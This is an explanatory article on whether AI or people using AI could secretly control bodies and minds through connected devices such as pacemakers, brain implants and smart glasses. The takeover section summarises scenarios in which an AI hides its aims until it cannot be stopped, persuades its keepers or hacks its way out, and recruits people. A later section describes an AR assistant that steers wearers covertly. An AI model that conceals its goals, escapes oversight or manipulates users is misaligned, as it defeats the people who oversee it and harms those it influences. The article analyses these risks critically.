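# Could AI Gain Hidden Control of Human Bodies and Minds Through Connected Devices?

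## What the concern is, and which devices it involves

The Internet of Bodies is a name for connected devices that people wear, swallow or have implanted, and that sense the body or act on it. Examples include fitness watches and pacemakers that send heart data to a clinic. Phones, earbuds and smart glasses are closely related. They do not act on internal organs, but they supply much of what their owners see and hear. All of these products run on software, and a growing part of that software is artificial intelligence (AI).

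The combination has led to a fear that an AI system, or a person using one, could change what people's bodies do, or what they think and choose, through the devices around them and without their noticing.

In *The Internet of Bodies* (2019), the law professor Andrea Matwyshyn defines the term as a network of human bodies that depend, at least in part, on the internet and related technologies to stay intact and to function. She traces this definition to a privacy law conference in June 2016. Others had already used the phrase more loosely, including a speaker on wearable clothing in 2013 and the magazine Vice in a 2014 headline, "The Internet of Bodies Is Coming, and You Could Get Hacked". Later descriptions focus on the devices. In RAND's *The Internet of Bodies* (2020), a video from the American policy research institute, the mathematician Mary Lee describes internet-connected devices that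 contain software and either collect personal health data or can alter the body's function. The World Economic Forum's *The Internet of Bodies Is Here* also describes devices that people attach to the body, implant or ingest.

### Four conditions

For the fear to come true, four things must hold at once:

- Reach: a channel runs from the AI system to the person.
- Effect: that channel can change the person's body or behaviour.
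- Direction: the AI, or whoever is using it, chooses the outcome.
- Concealment: the person does not notice.

Many alarming stories about connected devices meet two of these conditions and fail the others. Matwyshyn recounts a heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart, where the monitoring screen went black for about five minutes while the patient lay sedated. Anti-malware software on the computer had started one of its hourly scans. The patient survived. The software had reach and affected the patient's care, but nobody chose the result, and everyone in the room noticed.

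### What "control" can mean

The word "control" also covers influences of very different strength. Harming someone is the weakest in technical terms, though not in consequences. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned patients with a certain pacemaker to see their doctors for a software update, because a flaw in the code might let an attacker compromise the device and injure them. According to Matwyshyn, this was the first time the agency had recalled a device solely because of information security. Such an attacker would not need to understand the patient's mind.

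Disrupting means interrupting something a person relies on, as the virus scan did. It can harm someone even when their device only records. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a woman in Utrecht who used a brain implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Control of the implant eventually became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault. Nobody had interfered with it, but anyone who could switch off such a device would leave a user who depended on it as she did unable to start a conversation.

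Biasing means making a mood, an opinion or a choice more or less likely without determining it. One example involves deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, mainly to treat movement disorders. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by the computing college of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that poorly tuned stimulation can change a patient's mood. A lower mood may make some decisions more likely, but it does not determine which one the patient makes.

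The strongest form of control is producing a chosen thought or act. The same essay describes a 2016 experiment at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in which a paralysed monkey took steps after a stimulating probe turned activity in its cortex into commands for the nerves of its leg. The equipment produced the movement, but the monkey's own brain selected it. There is no comparable example for thoughts. Making someone decide to sell a house, for example, would require a device that could write that decision into the brain, and none of the devices described here can do so.

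These distinctions matter because people often use evidence for one level of influence to support claims about another. For example, a vulnerable pacemaker is good evidence that an outsider could hurt its owner, but it is no evidence that anyone could change the owner's beliefs.

### Devices by what they can do

For the question of hidden control, sorting devices by function works better than sorting them by location, which is a poor guide to influence. Matwyshyn divides the Internet of Bodies into three generations, a scheme that suits a history of the technology: devices outside the body, devices inside it, and a future generation that melds with it. In 2019 she placed society in the middle of that progression. One of her own examples, a bracelet that gives drivers an electric shock when they start to fall asleep at the wheel, sits entirely outside the body. Another, the "digital pill"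 that the FDA approved in 2017, goes into the stomach but only reports that the patient has taken it.

| What the device does | Examples | How it could affect the person |
|---|---|---|
| Only senses | Watches, glucose monitors, headsets that record brain waves through the scalp (EEG), digital pills | Indirectly, through whoever uses the data |
| Acts on the body | Insulin pumps, pacemakers, DBS and spinal stimulators, muscle stimulators | Directly, by drug or electric current |
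| Acts through the senses | Phones, earbuds, smart glasses | Through what the person sees and hears |

Many products fall into more than one row. A watch that measures the pulse also buzzes and displays messages. A device that only senses can still alter behaviour if somebody acts on its readings. Matwyshyn mentions classroom headbands that signal to teachers and parents when a child is allegedly paying attention. The headband does nothing to the child's brain, but a child who knows that a parent is watching the signal may well behave differently. A false reading from a glucose monitor could lead a patient to take the wrong dose of insulin.

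### Reading, writing and closed loops

Engineers say a device "reads" from the nervous system when it records signals there, and "writes" to it when it changes the system's activity, usually with electrical pulses. A brain-computer interface (BCI) does either or both and exchanges data with a computer.

Most of the recent progress has been in reading brain activity. Casey Harrell, an American with the paralysing disease ALS, has had electrodes in his brain since July 2023. According to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*, the electrodes pick up activity associated with speech, and software decodes it into phonemes, the units of sound that make up words. Reading without surgery is much cruder. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* discusses a study in which researchers reconstructed the rough meaning of language from brain scans. The decoder needed extensive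 training on each participant, who could defeat it by thinking about something else.

Writing to the cortex remains rare and coarse by comparison. Xing and colleagues summarise a study of five people who received small pulses through implanted electrodes over two to ten years. The pulses did write to the brain, but they produced sensations of touch, which are far from beliefs or intentions. Insulin pumps deliver a hormone and pacemakers stimulate the heart, so neither writes to the brain.

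A device can also work as a closed loop, measuring the body and adjusting its own action in response. The most familiar example is the automated insulin pump. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software compares the reading and its trend with a target range. The pump then delivers more or less insulin, the glucose level changes, and the sensor measures again. The FDA approved the first such "artificial pancreas" in 2016.

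A patient with an automated insulin pump chooses its settings and lets software decide most doses, rather than deciding every dose as they would with a syringe. An error or a malicious change could therefore take effect without anyone's approval. The pump offers little scope for directing a person, though, because it controls only blood sugar, which the patient can check. Patients will also often feel it when their blood sugar goes badly wrong.

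Adaptive DBS applies the same principle inside the brain. The device looks for a pattern of activity that accompanies symptoms, such as those of Parkinson's disease, and adjusts its pulses when the pattern appears. This loop is closer to the feared scenario because it adjusts brain activity, which patients have no everyday way to measure. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises the question of who controls behaviour when a system continuously estimates a person's emotional state and adjusts stimulation in response. Researchers are exploring such loops for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

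### How many people have them

Pacemakers and insulin pumps are routine medical devices, and millions of people rely on them. Implants that stimulate the brain are much less common. BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026) gives a worldwide total of more than 200,000 people, nearly all of them with commercial devices for deep brain stimulation (DBS) or for responsive neurostimulation, which sends pulses when it detects abnormal activity such as the start of a seizure. BCI Intel is an anonymous tracker, so its figure is reliable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The total does not seem to include spinal stimulators, which doctors use mainly to treat chronic pain.

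Experimental BCIs are even rarer, and counts vary with the criteria used. Xing and colleagues cite a review of long-term clinical trials between 1998 and 2023 that found 67 people with implants, and another, with broader criteria, that found 214. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* identified 80 separate participants in studies of people with motor impairments. There are only estimates for 2026. BCI Intel put the number at about 100 in March. Mariska Vansteensel, a BCI researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht, put it at around 150, according to a second-hand report in The Executive Brief.

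The total has probably grown since. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported 21 recipients in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month, the company said the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains investigational. Neuralink did not announce the trial's size or length.

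In early 2026, China became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for commercial use, a device from the Shanghai company Neuracle, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. The coin-sized implant sits in the skull, with electrodes on the outer membrane around the brain, and helps people with paralysis grasp objects. Only adults aged 18 to 60 with partial paralysis from a neck injury are eligible for it, according to Isaacs-Thomas (2026) in *ICYMI*.

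On these figures, people with established brain stimulators outnumber those with experimental BCIs by roughly a thousand to one, and phone users far outnumber both. Phones reach nearly everyone but can affect them only through their eyes and ears. The devices that connect directly to the brain are limited to small groups of patients under medical supervision.

### Where AI already sits

Today's BCIs use AI mainly for decoding. Signals from neurons are noisy, differ from person to person and drift over time, but machine learning can find the patterns in them that correspond to an intended word or movement. Developers are now training on much larger collections of recordings. Neuralink made calibration several times faster by training a model on 50,000 hours of brain signals, according to a report on a Russian technology site (Jin, 2026, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше,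 чем у здоровых людей*). Its competitor Synchron plans to develop a general-purpose "brain foundation model" with the chipmaker NVIDIA that would learn directly from its implants' recordings, Fierce Biotech reports in *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*.

Paradromics, an implant developer in Texas, announced a collaboration with NVIDIA on 23 November 2026 that shows this arrangement in more detail. The company's current control unit contains a small NVIDIA computer and connects to a workstation, where machine-learning models decode intended speech from brain signals. The partners plan two ways of producing that speech. The first converts brain signals directly into sound, with a target delay from computing and data transport of under 10 milliseconds. The second converts them into text, which passes through a language model and is then spoken by a synthetic voice, with a target of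 under 100 milliseconds. The decoders are also meant to recalibrate themselves in the background during use. For 2027, the partners plan to add finer control of movement and models that combine vision, language and action, so that a user could direct a machine that interprets its surroundings.

These devices only read brain activity, so the AI cannot directly change what the user thinks. But the user speaks to other people through it, and a language model that fills in probable words could shift what the person appears to say. The system also recalibrates in the background, so its behaviour changes without the user deliberately doing anything. A plainly wrong word would be obvious at once, but slightly blander or more agreeable phrasing might go unnoticed. Harrell can correct the text with an eye tracker before the computer speaks it, but a system that produces speech within a few hundredths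 of a second of the brain activity leaves no time for that.

AI plays a smaller role in stimulation so far. Adaptive DBS already uses algorithms that respond to a measured brain signal. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a more ambitious version as a way to improve on present devices, in which AI learns how each patient's brain signals and behaviour relate to the best settings. A learning system would then control the stimulation as well as the reading of brain signals.

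Leading AI developers have also begun to take an interest in BCIs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 15 January 2026 that it had joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a BCI start-up. The round raised about $250 million, according to press reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), said the two companies would work together on scientific foundation models, and that such interfaces would benefit from AI that can interpret intent and adapt to individuals. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The announcement called the project "an ambitious idea" that the founders hoped to turn into products, but it described no device and gave no date for one.

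## The case that advanced AI could take control of people through connected devices

Some people who take this danger seriously think an AI system with aims of its own could take control of people to achieve them. Others think a government or some other group could use AI to rule more completely than any earlier government could.

News coverage often blurs the difference between AI taking control of people and humans using technology to manipulate them. In 2017, a group of 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers called the Morningside Group published a comment in Nature on AI and neurotechnology. Newsweek described their concern as "Artificial intelligence could hijack brain-computer interfaces and take control of our minds". An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, points out that this is not exactly what the group had warned of. In the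 passage quoted in Futurism's *Brain Hacking*, the group worries about human culprits, with new ways for "corporations, hackers, governments or anyone else" to exploit and manipulate people.

### An AI with aims of its own

The best-known source for this view is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect far better than people in nearly every field that matters. Bostrom also allows for a narrower kind that outclasses people in only one field, as AlphaZero does in board games. An AI that outclassed people only in hacking and persuasion might be able to control them.

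The argument is that an AI that plans much better than its opponents will find routes to control that they have not thought of, so blocking the routes they know about will not stop it. If it can also hack and persuade better than people can, any channel between it and them is a possible route. Almost any goal is easier to reach with people's help than against their resistance, so the AI would have a reason to use those channels. It would also have a reason to hide what it was doing while people could still switch it off. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system prepares in secret, perhaps by persuading its keepers to give it internet access or by hacking its way out. It can recruit people to do physical work for it, and it acts openly only once it is too strong to stop.

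In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue more starkly that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of a superintelligent system, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. They do not claim to know how it would win, but a beginner can also be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves.

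In both books, persuasion, along with hacking, money and new technology, plays a much larger part in an AI's rise to power than implants or wearables do. Bostrom discusses brain-computer interfaces chiefly as a way to make humans more intelligent, and he doubts that healthy people will adopt them widely any time soon. Other people have extended the books' argument to claim that an AI would seize control through pacemakers or brain implants.

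The argument extends easily to connected devices, which would give such a system another way to influence people. It could threaten someone through an insulin pump or influence their opinions through a phone. But even a very intelligent AI could not make a device do something it is physically unable to do, such as make a pacemaker stimulate the brain. It is also unclear why an AI that could persuade almost anyone by talking to them would bother with an implant that few people have. Devices matter to this argument mainly where they can do something that conversation cannot.

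Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that people's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that none exists. Because the same reply could be made about any device, it supports general caution about very capable systems but cannot show that a particular implant is dangerous. The argument also assumes that an AI would want such control, which is a separate question.

### A government that uses AI

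The political version of the argument is older than today's AI. The economist Bryan Caplan made it in his chapter "The totalitarian threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a preview on the economics site Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether this was inherent or just luck.

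His answer depends on succession. A totalitarian state with free neighbours has to let its future leaders see something of the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind, but what they see weakens their faith in the system. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped to solve this succession problem. He saw the great political danger as movement towards a world government, which would leave no free countries for comparison. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists better surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for dictators among the technologies that worried him.

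Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork (quoted on Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower. But "perpetual" is a stricter test than a thousand years, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

Later writers added AI. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects AI to allow automated monitoring of everything that happens in public, physically and online. Ord also notes that encrypted messages and the internet help rebels. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, says lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could make totalitarianism robust. A government could do most of this with cameras and phones, without implanting anything in people.

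### Rafferty's argument, step by step

Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, makes the most detailed case that brain devices in particular could help make a worldwide dictatorship permanent. Rafferty credits Caplan with identifying brain scanning as a help to dictators, but says that Caplan mentioned it only briefly, as a form of surveillance, and overlooked brain stimulation. Rafferty treats brain-computer interfaces as a "risk factor", meaning that they would make this catastrophe more likely without being catastrophic in themselves.

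The argument begins with devices that read brain activity. A government can already track what people do, but it cannot tell when a careful official has silently lost faith. Rafferty expects future BCIs to expose such people by matching their emotions to what they are thinking about. The paper cites research in which devices decoded speech from brain activity, distinguished positive emotions from negative ones, and detected that people recognised things they could not consciously remember seeing. Companies would collect such data to improve their products, and governments would demand it, as they already do with other personal data.

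Rafferty goes too far in saying that this would detect dissent "without fail". The cited research shows that machines can detect some mental states, but a secret dissenter has good reason not to cooperate. In the brain-scan study described earlier, participants could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else.

A device that could also write signals to the brain could cause pain or fear whenever it detected a forbidden thought. Machine-learning programs would search the recordings for hostility to the state and trigger the punishment in real time. The scheme depends on AI for this because no police force could go through a whole nation's brain signals by hand. Alternatively, the device could stimulate loyalty and dampen anger so that dissent never formed. Only this second method comes close to hidden control, because people may not notice that they never get angry, whereas they would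 soon work out why they felt pain after disloyal thoughts.

The evidence for this step is weaker. Rafferty relies heavily on a 1969 book by the neuroscientist José Delgado, *Physical Control of the Mind*, for the claim that stimulation can trigger and suppress emotions. Two of the other cited studies, on conditioning and aversion, used mice. Rafferty's source for the claim that BCIs can already tie emotions to particular concepts is a 2018 article about the future of neurotechnology. Causing pain or shifting a mood is also far simpler than making someone loyal to only one government.

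If both steps worked, such regimes would stop falling. Revolts and coups would end because nobody would want them, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Caplan thought a stable totalitarian order would need to cover the world, so that its subjects had nothing better to compare it with. Rafferty argues that a single totalitarian country could be stable, because its people could look at richer and freer neighbours without being tempted. The government could also crush dissent without losing support, and captured rebels, once implanted, would willingly lead the police to their friends. Ordinary dictators would then have a strong reason to become totalitarian.

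Rafferty does not fully answer Caplan's question about succession, though. Implants might make everyone loyal, but somebody has to decide whom they are loyal to, and somebody has to run the system. When the dictator dies, or when two heirs fall out, rivals would compete for control of the implants. The people who operate them could then choose the next ruler, as palace guards have done many times.

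At present, democracies sometimes collapse into dictatorship, and dictatorships sometimes become democracies. The last step of the argument is that if dictatorships could no longer become democracies, every free country would eventually become a dictatorship. Rafferty does not say how long this would take.

The share of countries that are free in the long run depends heavily on whether unfree ones can recover. Suppose that a free country has a 10% chance of losing its freedom in any century, and an unfree one has a 10% chance of becoming free. The long-run share of free countries equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so half will be free. If the chance of recovery drops to 1%, the free share settles at about 9%. If it drops to zero, free countries gradually disappear, with about 35% of the original ones still free after a thousand years and 4% after three thousand.

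These rates are invented, but they show that most of Rafferty's worry remains even if a few dictatorships fall. The calculation also assumes that free countries will keep collapsing as often as before. If they also became ten times harder to topple, both rates would be 1% and half of all countries would again be free. This could happen. 80,000 Hours points out that good lie detection would let people prove their honesty when the stakes are high, and a democracy could use it to screen its generals for coup plots. Rafferty would presumably reply that democracies have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. That is true, but no past democracy had this technology either.

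Rafferty considers several defences and has little confidence in any of them. Governments could ban non-medical implants, but they often drop such protections in a crisis. Companies could offer good headsets that only read brain activity, though these might just increase demand for implants. Keeping the technology from dictators would be hard, because BCIs need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium. Rafferty also suggests that outsiders could free people by disabling their implants with electromagnetic pulses or cyberattacks. If that worked, the regimes would be less secure than Rafferty otherwise assumes.

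An earlier version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), concluded that the danger was comparable to that of nuclear war even on conservative estimates. The journal paper omits this comparison and instead calls for better estimates of how likely totalitarianism is in the first place.

### The devices this would take

The main objection is that the necessary technology does not exist. To control a population in this way, a government would need cheap, precise devices that could both read and write brain activity, implanted in most of its citizens. Today, only small groups of patients have brain implants of any kind.

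Rafferty accepts that today's devices are too costly, bulky, invasive and imprecise, but expects these problems to be solved quickly because so many companies and governments are working on them. Rafferty's evidence includes a forecast that the global BCI market would grow from $1.36 billion in 2019 to $3.85 billion in 2027. Rafferty calls this growth of 283%, but it is 183%. The forecast also includes non-invasive devices and uses such as gaming, so it is very weak evidence about implants that could alter a person's loyalties.

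There is better evidence that governments are interested in this technology, though their interest does not mean it works. The Council of the EU (2024) reports growing investment in BCIs, especially in the United States and China. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the use of neuroscience to manipulate thought and behaviour as "a present and increasing challenge". According to Erler and Müller, the American and Chinese armed forces are reportedly looking at BCIs for silent communication and faster decisions.

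A more modest version of Rafferty's argument avoids part of the objection. A dictator does not need to control everyone, since coups usually come from generals and senior officials. Regularly scanning the brains of a few thousand of them would require far fewer devices and no stimulation. Even inaccurate scans might lead people who believed in them to censor their own thoughts, although a ruler who trusted bad readings would also purge loyal officials and promote disloyal ones. This is more plausible than a nation of implanted citizens, but it is surveillance and intimidation that everyone involved would know about, rather than hidden control.

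Read-only brain devices could also supply information that helps someone manipulate people by ordinary means, such as through a screen or a conversation. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* warns that whoever holds data on people's emotions could exploit it for marketing, and that knowledge of people's intentions could lead to blackmail.

O'Brien and Nelson (2020), in *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, make a much more cautious forecast than Rafferty. They say a bad actor might one day achieve "limited influence over the behavior of a population", but only if BCIs become common and neuroscience becomes far more advanced. They think commercial use may be a long way off. They raise the matter now because early design choices are hard to undo, as the security flaws in existing medical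 devices show.

In a 2013 experiment at the University of Washington, a researcher's brain signal, recorded through the scalp, travelled over the internet and triggered a magnetic pulse to a second person's brain, which moved that person's hand. This was remote control over a body, but it was limited to one movement in a willing participant, which is very far from influencing a population.

### Would merging with AI protect people?

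Rafferty's scenario also requires healthy people to accept brain implants, and Elon Musk of Neuralink has offered a reason they might. As Erler and Müller summarise the reasoning, progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they radically enhance themselves by merging with it. The Future of Life Institute quotes Musk as saying that a high-bandwidth brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep AI that is more capable than people under human control, and the usefulness problem is what people could still contribute.

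If a person with an AI link could do far more than a person without one, anyone who refused the link would fall behind. Erler and Müller think the case for a genuine fusion of humans and machines will probably grow stronger as AI overtakes people in more fields. OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs suggests that AI developers take the possibility of such a fusion seriously.

Critics reply that a link that carries information into the brain could also carry an attack. Erler and Müller describe three things a hacker could do with a BCI: steal brain data, take over a machine that the user controls, or, if the link runs both ways, take over the input to the brain. *Mind the gap*, a paper on the oversight of implant research, similarly warns that a hacked two-way implant could lead to actions the user did not intend. An AI trying to influence people could reach a connected brain more easily than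 an unconnected one, so merging would create the channel for control that people fear.

Another dispute is whether bandwidth is the bottleneck. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* calls the bandwidth story misleading. Bostrom made the related point in 2014 that our eyes already deliver a great deal of information and the slow part is making sense of it, so a faster connection would not by itself make anyone think faster. The moratorium's supporters also worry that companies would use brain data to keep people hooked on their products, as many digital services already try to do.

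Musk's proposal also has a deeper problem, which is that connecting to an AI gives a person no power over it unless the AI already does what that person wants. If it does, the control problem is largely solved without an implant, and if it doesn't, the person has connected their brain to something they cannot control. Merging might still help people stay useful, but as a solution to the control problem it seems to assume the control it is supposed to provide.

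### Which premises can be tested

Both versions of the argument combine claims about technology, which researchers can investigate now, with claims about the far future, which they cannot.

| Premise | Used in | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can persuade or deceive people better than other people can | AI with its own aims | Controlled experiments on opinions and behaviour |
| AI can take over connected devices | AI with its own aims | Security tests and real incidents |
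| AI would seek such control and hide it | AI with its own aims | Tests of how models behave when they could gain by deceiving |
| Devices can reveal attitudes that someone is hiding | Government using AI | Decoding studies with people who try to resist |
| Stimulation can create loyalty to a chosen person or idea | Government using AI | Effects recorded in patients and volunteers |
| Healthy people will have precise two-way implants in large numbers | Government using AI; merging | Approvals, prices and numbers of users |
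| Regimes that use such implants never fall | Government using AI | No direct test; history offers only loose parallels |

Rafferty's argument depends most on the claim about loyalty. If that claim is false, a government could still use brain devices to spy on people and hurt them, but its subjects could go on hating it. The AI version of the argument depends less on any one device. Even if brain stimulation were useless for control, an AI that could persuade and hack well enough would still have other ways to reach people.

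## The case that the danger is nearer and more ordinary

Many security researchers, ethicists who study brain technology and critics of wearable AI think people should worry about connected devices now, even without superintelligence or widespread implants. Researchers have already found security flaws in medical devices, and persuasive software is on sale. In their view, the culprit is more likely to be a criminal, an advertiser or a relative than a rogue AI, and the victim will usually have chosen the device and found it useful.

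### Protecting against accidents and against attackers

In *Neurosecurity* (2009), Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno pointed out a gap in how developers check devices that connect to the nervous system. Standard engineering, medical trials and ethical review can make a device safe and ethically acceptable, but none of them ensures that it will withstand someone trying to alter, block or listen in on its signals. The researchers called the missing work "neurosecurity".

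Safety engineers estimate how often something will go wrong by chance, so they may reasonably accept a dangerous combination of settings that would come up by accident only once in a million hours of use. But an attacker who knows about that combination can produce it on purpose, however rare it is in normal use. Medical trials don't test for this either, because they show how a device behaves when patients and doctors use it as intended and nobody is trying to break in.

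The Mind Hacks blog post *Ghost in the machine* (2009) compared the implants of the time to televisions. Anyone with the right remote control can change the channel, but everyone assumes only the owner would want to. Few implants, if any, checked whether the person changing the settings had permission.

Kohno's group had already shown that an outsider could wirelessly disable an implanted heart defibrillator or make it trigger a potentially fatal rhythm. They did this from 10 centimetres away, and they thought the risk to patients at the time was very low. They still expected some future hackers to target neural devices if they got the chance.

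This argument relied on an analogy between defibrillators and brain implants. Justin Williams, a neural engineer who was not involved in the research, replied that the devices then available were not susceptible to attack. In the University of Wisconsin's *The next hacking frontier*, he says that security should advance in step with the technology, and that fear of future risks should not hold the field back. Both sides therefore thought patients were in little danger in 2009. But implants stay in the body for years, which favours Kohno's side, because manufacturers have to protect patients from attacks that people may discover long after the operation.

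The attacker could also be the patient. Next Nature's *The next hacking frontier* (2009) suggests that patients might hack their own deep brain stimulators to improve their mood or get more pain relief.

Headset makers that run app stores may also have little legal incentive to remove apps that misuse brain data. *App Stores for the Brain*, a paper on software for consumer BCIs, notes that American law shields platforms from liability for apps that other companies submit. Sixteen years after Kohno's group issued its warning, the World Economic Forum's *The neurosecurity stack* (2025) still called for layers of security and oversight around neurotechnology.

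### A control loop around the wearer

In a guest post for VentureBeat, Louis Rosenberg, a pioneer of augmented reality, writes that he expects the larger threat to come from products people are glad to buy, such as glasses, pendants and earbuds that contain an AI assistant, rather than from "creepy brain implants". A wearable assistant's replies can change what its user does next, whereas a bicycle makes its rider faster but still goes where the rider steers.

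Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, explains the danger by comparing the assistant to a thermostat. A thermostat, like an automated insulin pump, runs a control loop, which it uses to keep a room near a target temperature. In Rosenberg's comparison, a person takes the place of the room, and the target is an "influence objective", such as getting the wearer to enter a particular shop and buy a particular product.

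| Step | Thermostat | Wearable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | The thermometer reads the room's temperature | Cameras, microphones and body sensors record what the wearer does, says and looks at |
| Infer | The thermostat compares the reading with the target | An AI model estimates the wearer's mood, attention and intentions |
| Act | The heater turns on or off | The assistant says or shows something that should move the wearer towards the objective |
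| Measure | The thermometer reads the temperature again | The sensors pick up the wearer's reaction, and the assistant keeps or changes its tactic |

Rosenberg's main example is a man sitting in a coffeehouse in augmented-reality glasses, which can add realistic images to his surroundings. He wants a new car, and a sponsor has paid to reach him. While he is looking away, the glasses add a virtual couple at the next table. They make small talk until the system detects from his eyes and face that he is listening, and then they talk about how much they like their new car. If he perks up when they mention the engine, they say more about performance. If his attention fades when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject. He thinks he is overhearing real people and doesn't know that his reactions are steering their conversation.

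This scene requires glasses that can make convincing people appear in a room. Rosenberg distinguishes such devices from today's smart glasses, which only overlay information on the wearer's view. But a voice in an earbud could run the same loop without any illusion, and companies are already working on the sensing. Sarwar (2026), in *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses*, reports that Meta is testing glasses that would gather information about the wearer's life and feed it to an AI agent. Loeffler (2026), in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face*, reports that Google, Samsung and Snap are also pursuing glasses, but thinks earbuds are better suited to a conversational assistant.

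Politicians have so far paid more attention to the recording. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that the US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta in October 2026 of selling camera glasses that were "tailor-made" for invading privacy. Rosenberg worries more about what an assistant could do with such information while the wearer is still listening.

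Like a good salesperson, an AI character can watch a customer's face and change tactics. The difference, Rosenberg argues, is that the customer can usually read the salesperson too, whereas an AI character's face and voice show only what its operator wants them to show. The system may also remember how the customer reacted to every earlier pitch. It could appear as a different character each time, so that the customer seems to be meeting strangers while the company behind them keeps learning about the customer.

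The thermostat comparison makes the loop easy to understand, but it makes influence look easier than it is. A heater reliably warms a room, and a thermometer reliably measures the result. Pupil size is a less reliable measure of interest because it also changes with the light, and an assistant that detects resistance may have nothing to say that would overcome it. A control loop can work correctly and still have little effect if its output is too weak. Rosenberg's prediction of "superhuman persuasiveness" depends on how strongly conversation can influence people, which he does not measure.

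Rosenberg would ban AI agents from running such loops to persuade people. In a separate essay, Rosenberg (2026) allows exceptions for medical, health and educational uses that the user has chosen. He would also make agents say when they are speaking for a sponsor, though he would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

Warnings alone may not protect people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of warnings about manipulation during AI conversations, points out that people may recognise that an agent is manipulative and still follow its advice. A warning could even reassure them that it is safe to keep talking.

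### Acting on a desire that someone else produced

If someone secretly changes a person's mood or impulses, and that person then does what they feel like doing, it is not obvious whether the person has lost any freedom. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) examine this question in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, where brainjacking means the unauthorised control of another person's brain implant. They knew of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator at the time, but thought one realistic enough to consider in advance.

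Pugh and colleagues start from the idea that autonomous people can form a plan of life, revise it and pursue it. Someone can interfere with the pursuit without changing the plan. If a hacker switches off the stimulator of a man with Parkinson's disease, his symptoms return and he may be unable to do what he intended, but his intentions are still his own. Hacking a pacemaker could have a similar effect. Pugh and colleagues call this a loss of practical autonomy. Changing what someone wants instead affects their decisional autonomy, the ability to make decisions in light of their own desires and plans.

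Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own. Internalists think a desire is authentic if the person still accepts it after reflecting on it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who acts on his craving but wishes it did not move him, so the craving fails this test. Externalists think an authentic desire must also have come about in the right way.

Betty, one of the paper's imaginary patients, has severe anorexia and agrees to deep brain stimulation, which seems to improve her eating. She then becomes reluctant to continue because she sees anorexia as part of who she is. Her parents grow more worried about her health and consider taking control of the stimulator.

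Suppose they do, and it works. Betty now wants to eat. She asks herself whether she is happy to have this desire, decides that she is, and has lunch. An internalist would say she eats autonomously. The stimulation may even have made her better at deciding, if her illness had been distorting her values.

An externalist would ask how she came to want lunch. On this view, her decision is not autonomous if she would have reason to object to how her parents produced the desire, even if she sincerely endorses the decision now. An externalist might even regard her earlier refusal to eat as autonomous, if she accepted the process that led to it. Whichever view of the lunch is right, her parents also overrode her wish to stop the treatment. That is a serious wrong if she was competent to refuse, and much harder to judge if she was not.

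For an internalist, secretly changing someone's mood undermines their autonomy only if they would reject the resulting desire or can no longer reflect on it properly. For an externalist, it undermines autonomy whenever the person would have reason to object to how the desire arose. Pugh and colleagues do not choose between these accounts.

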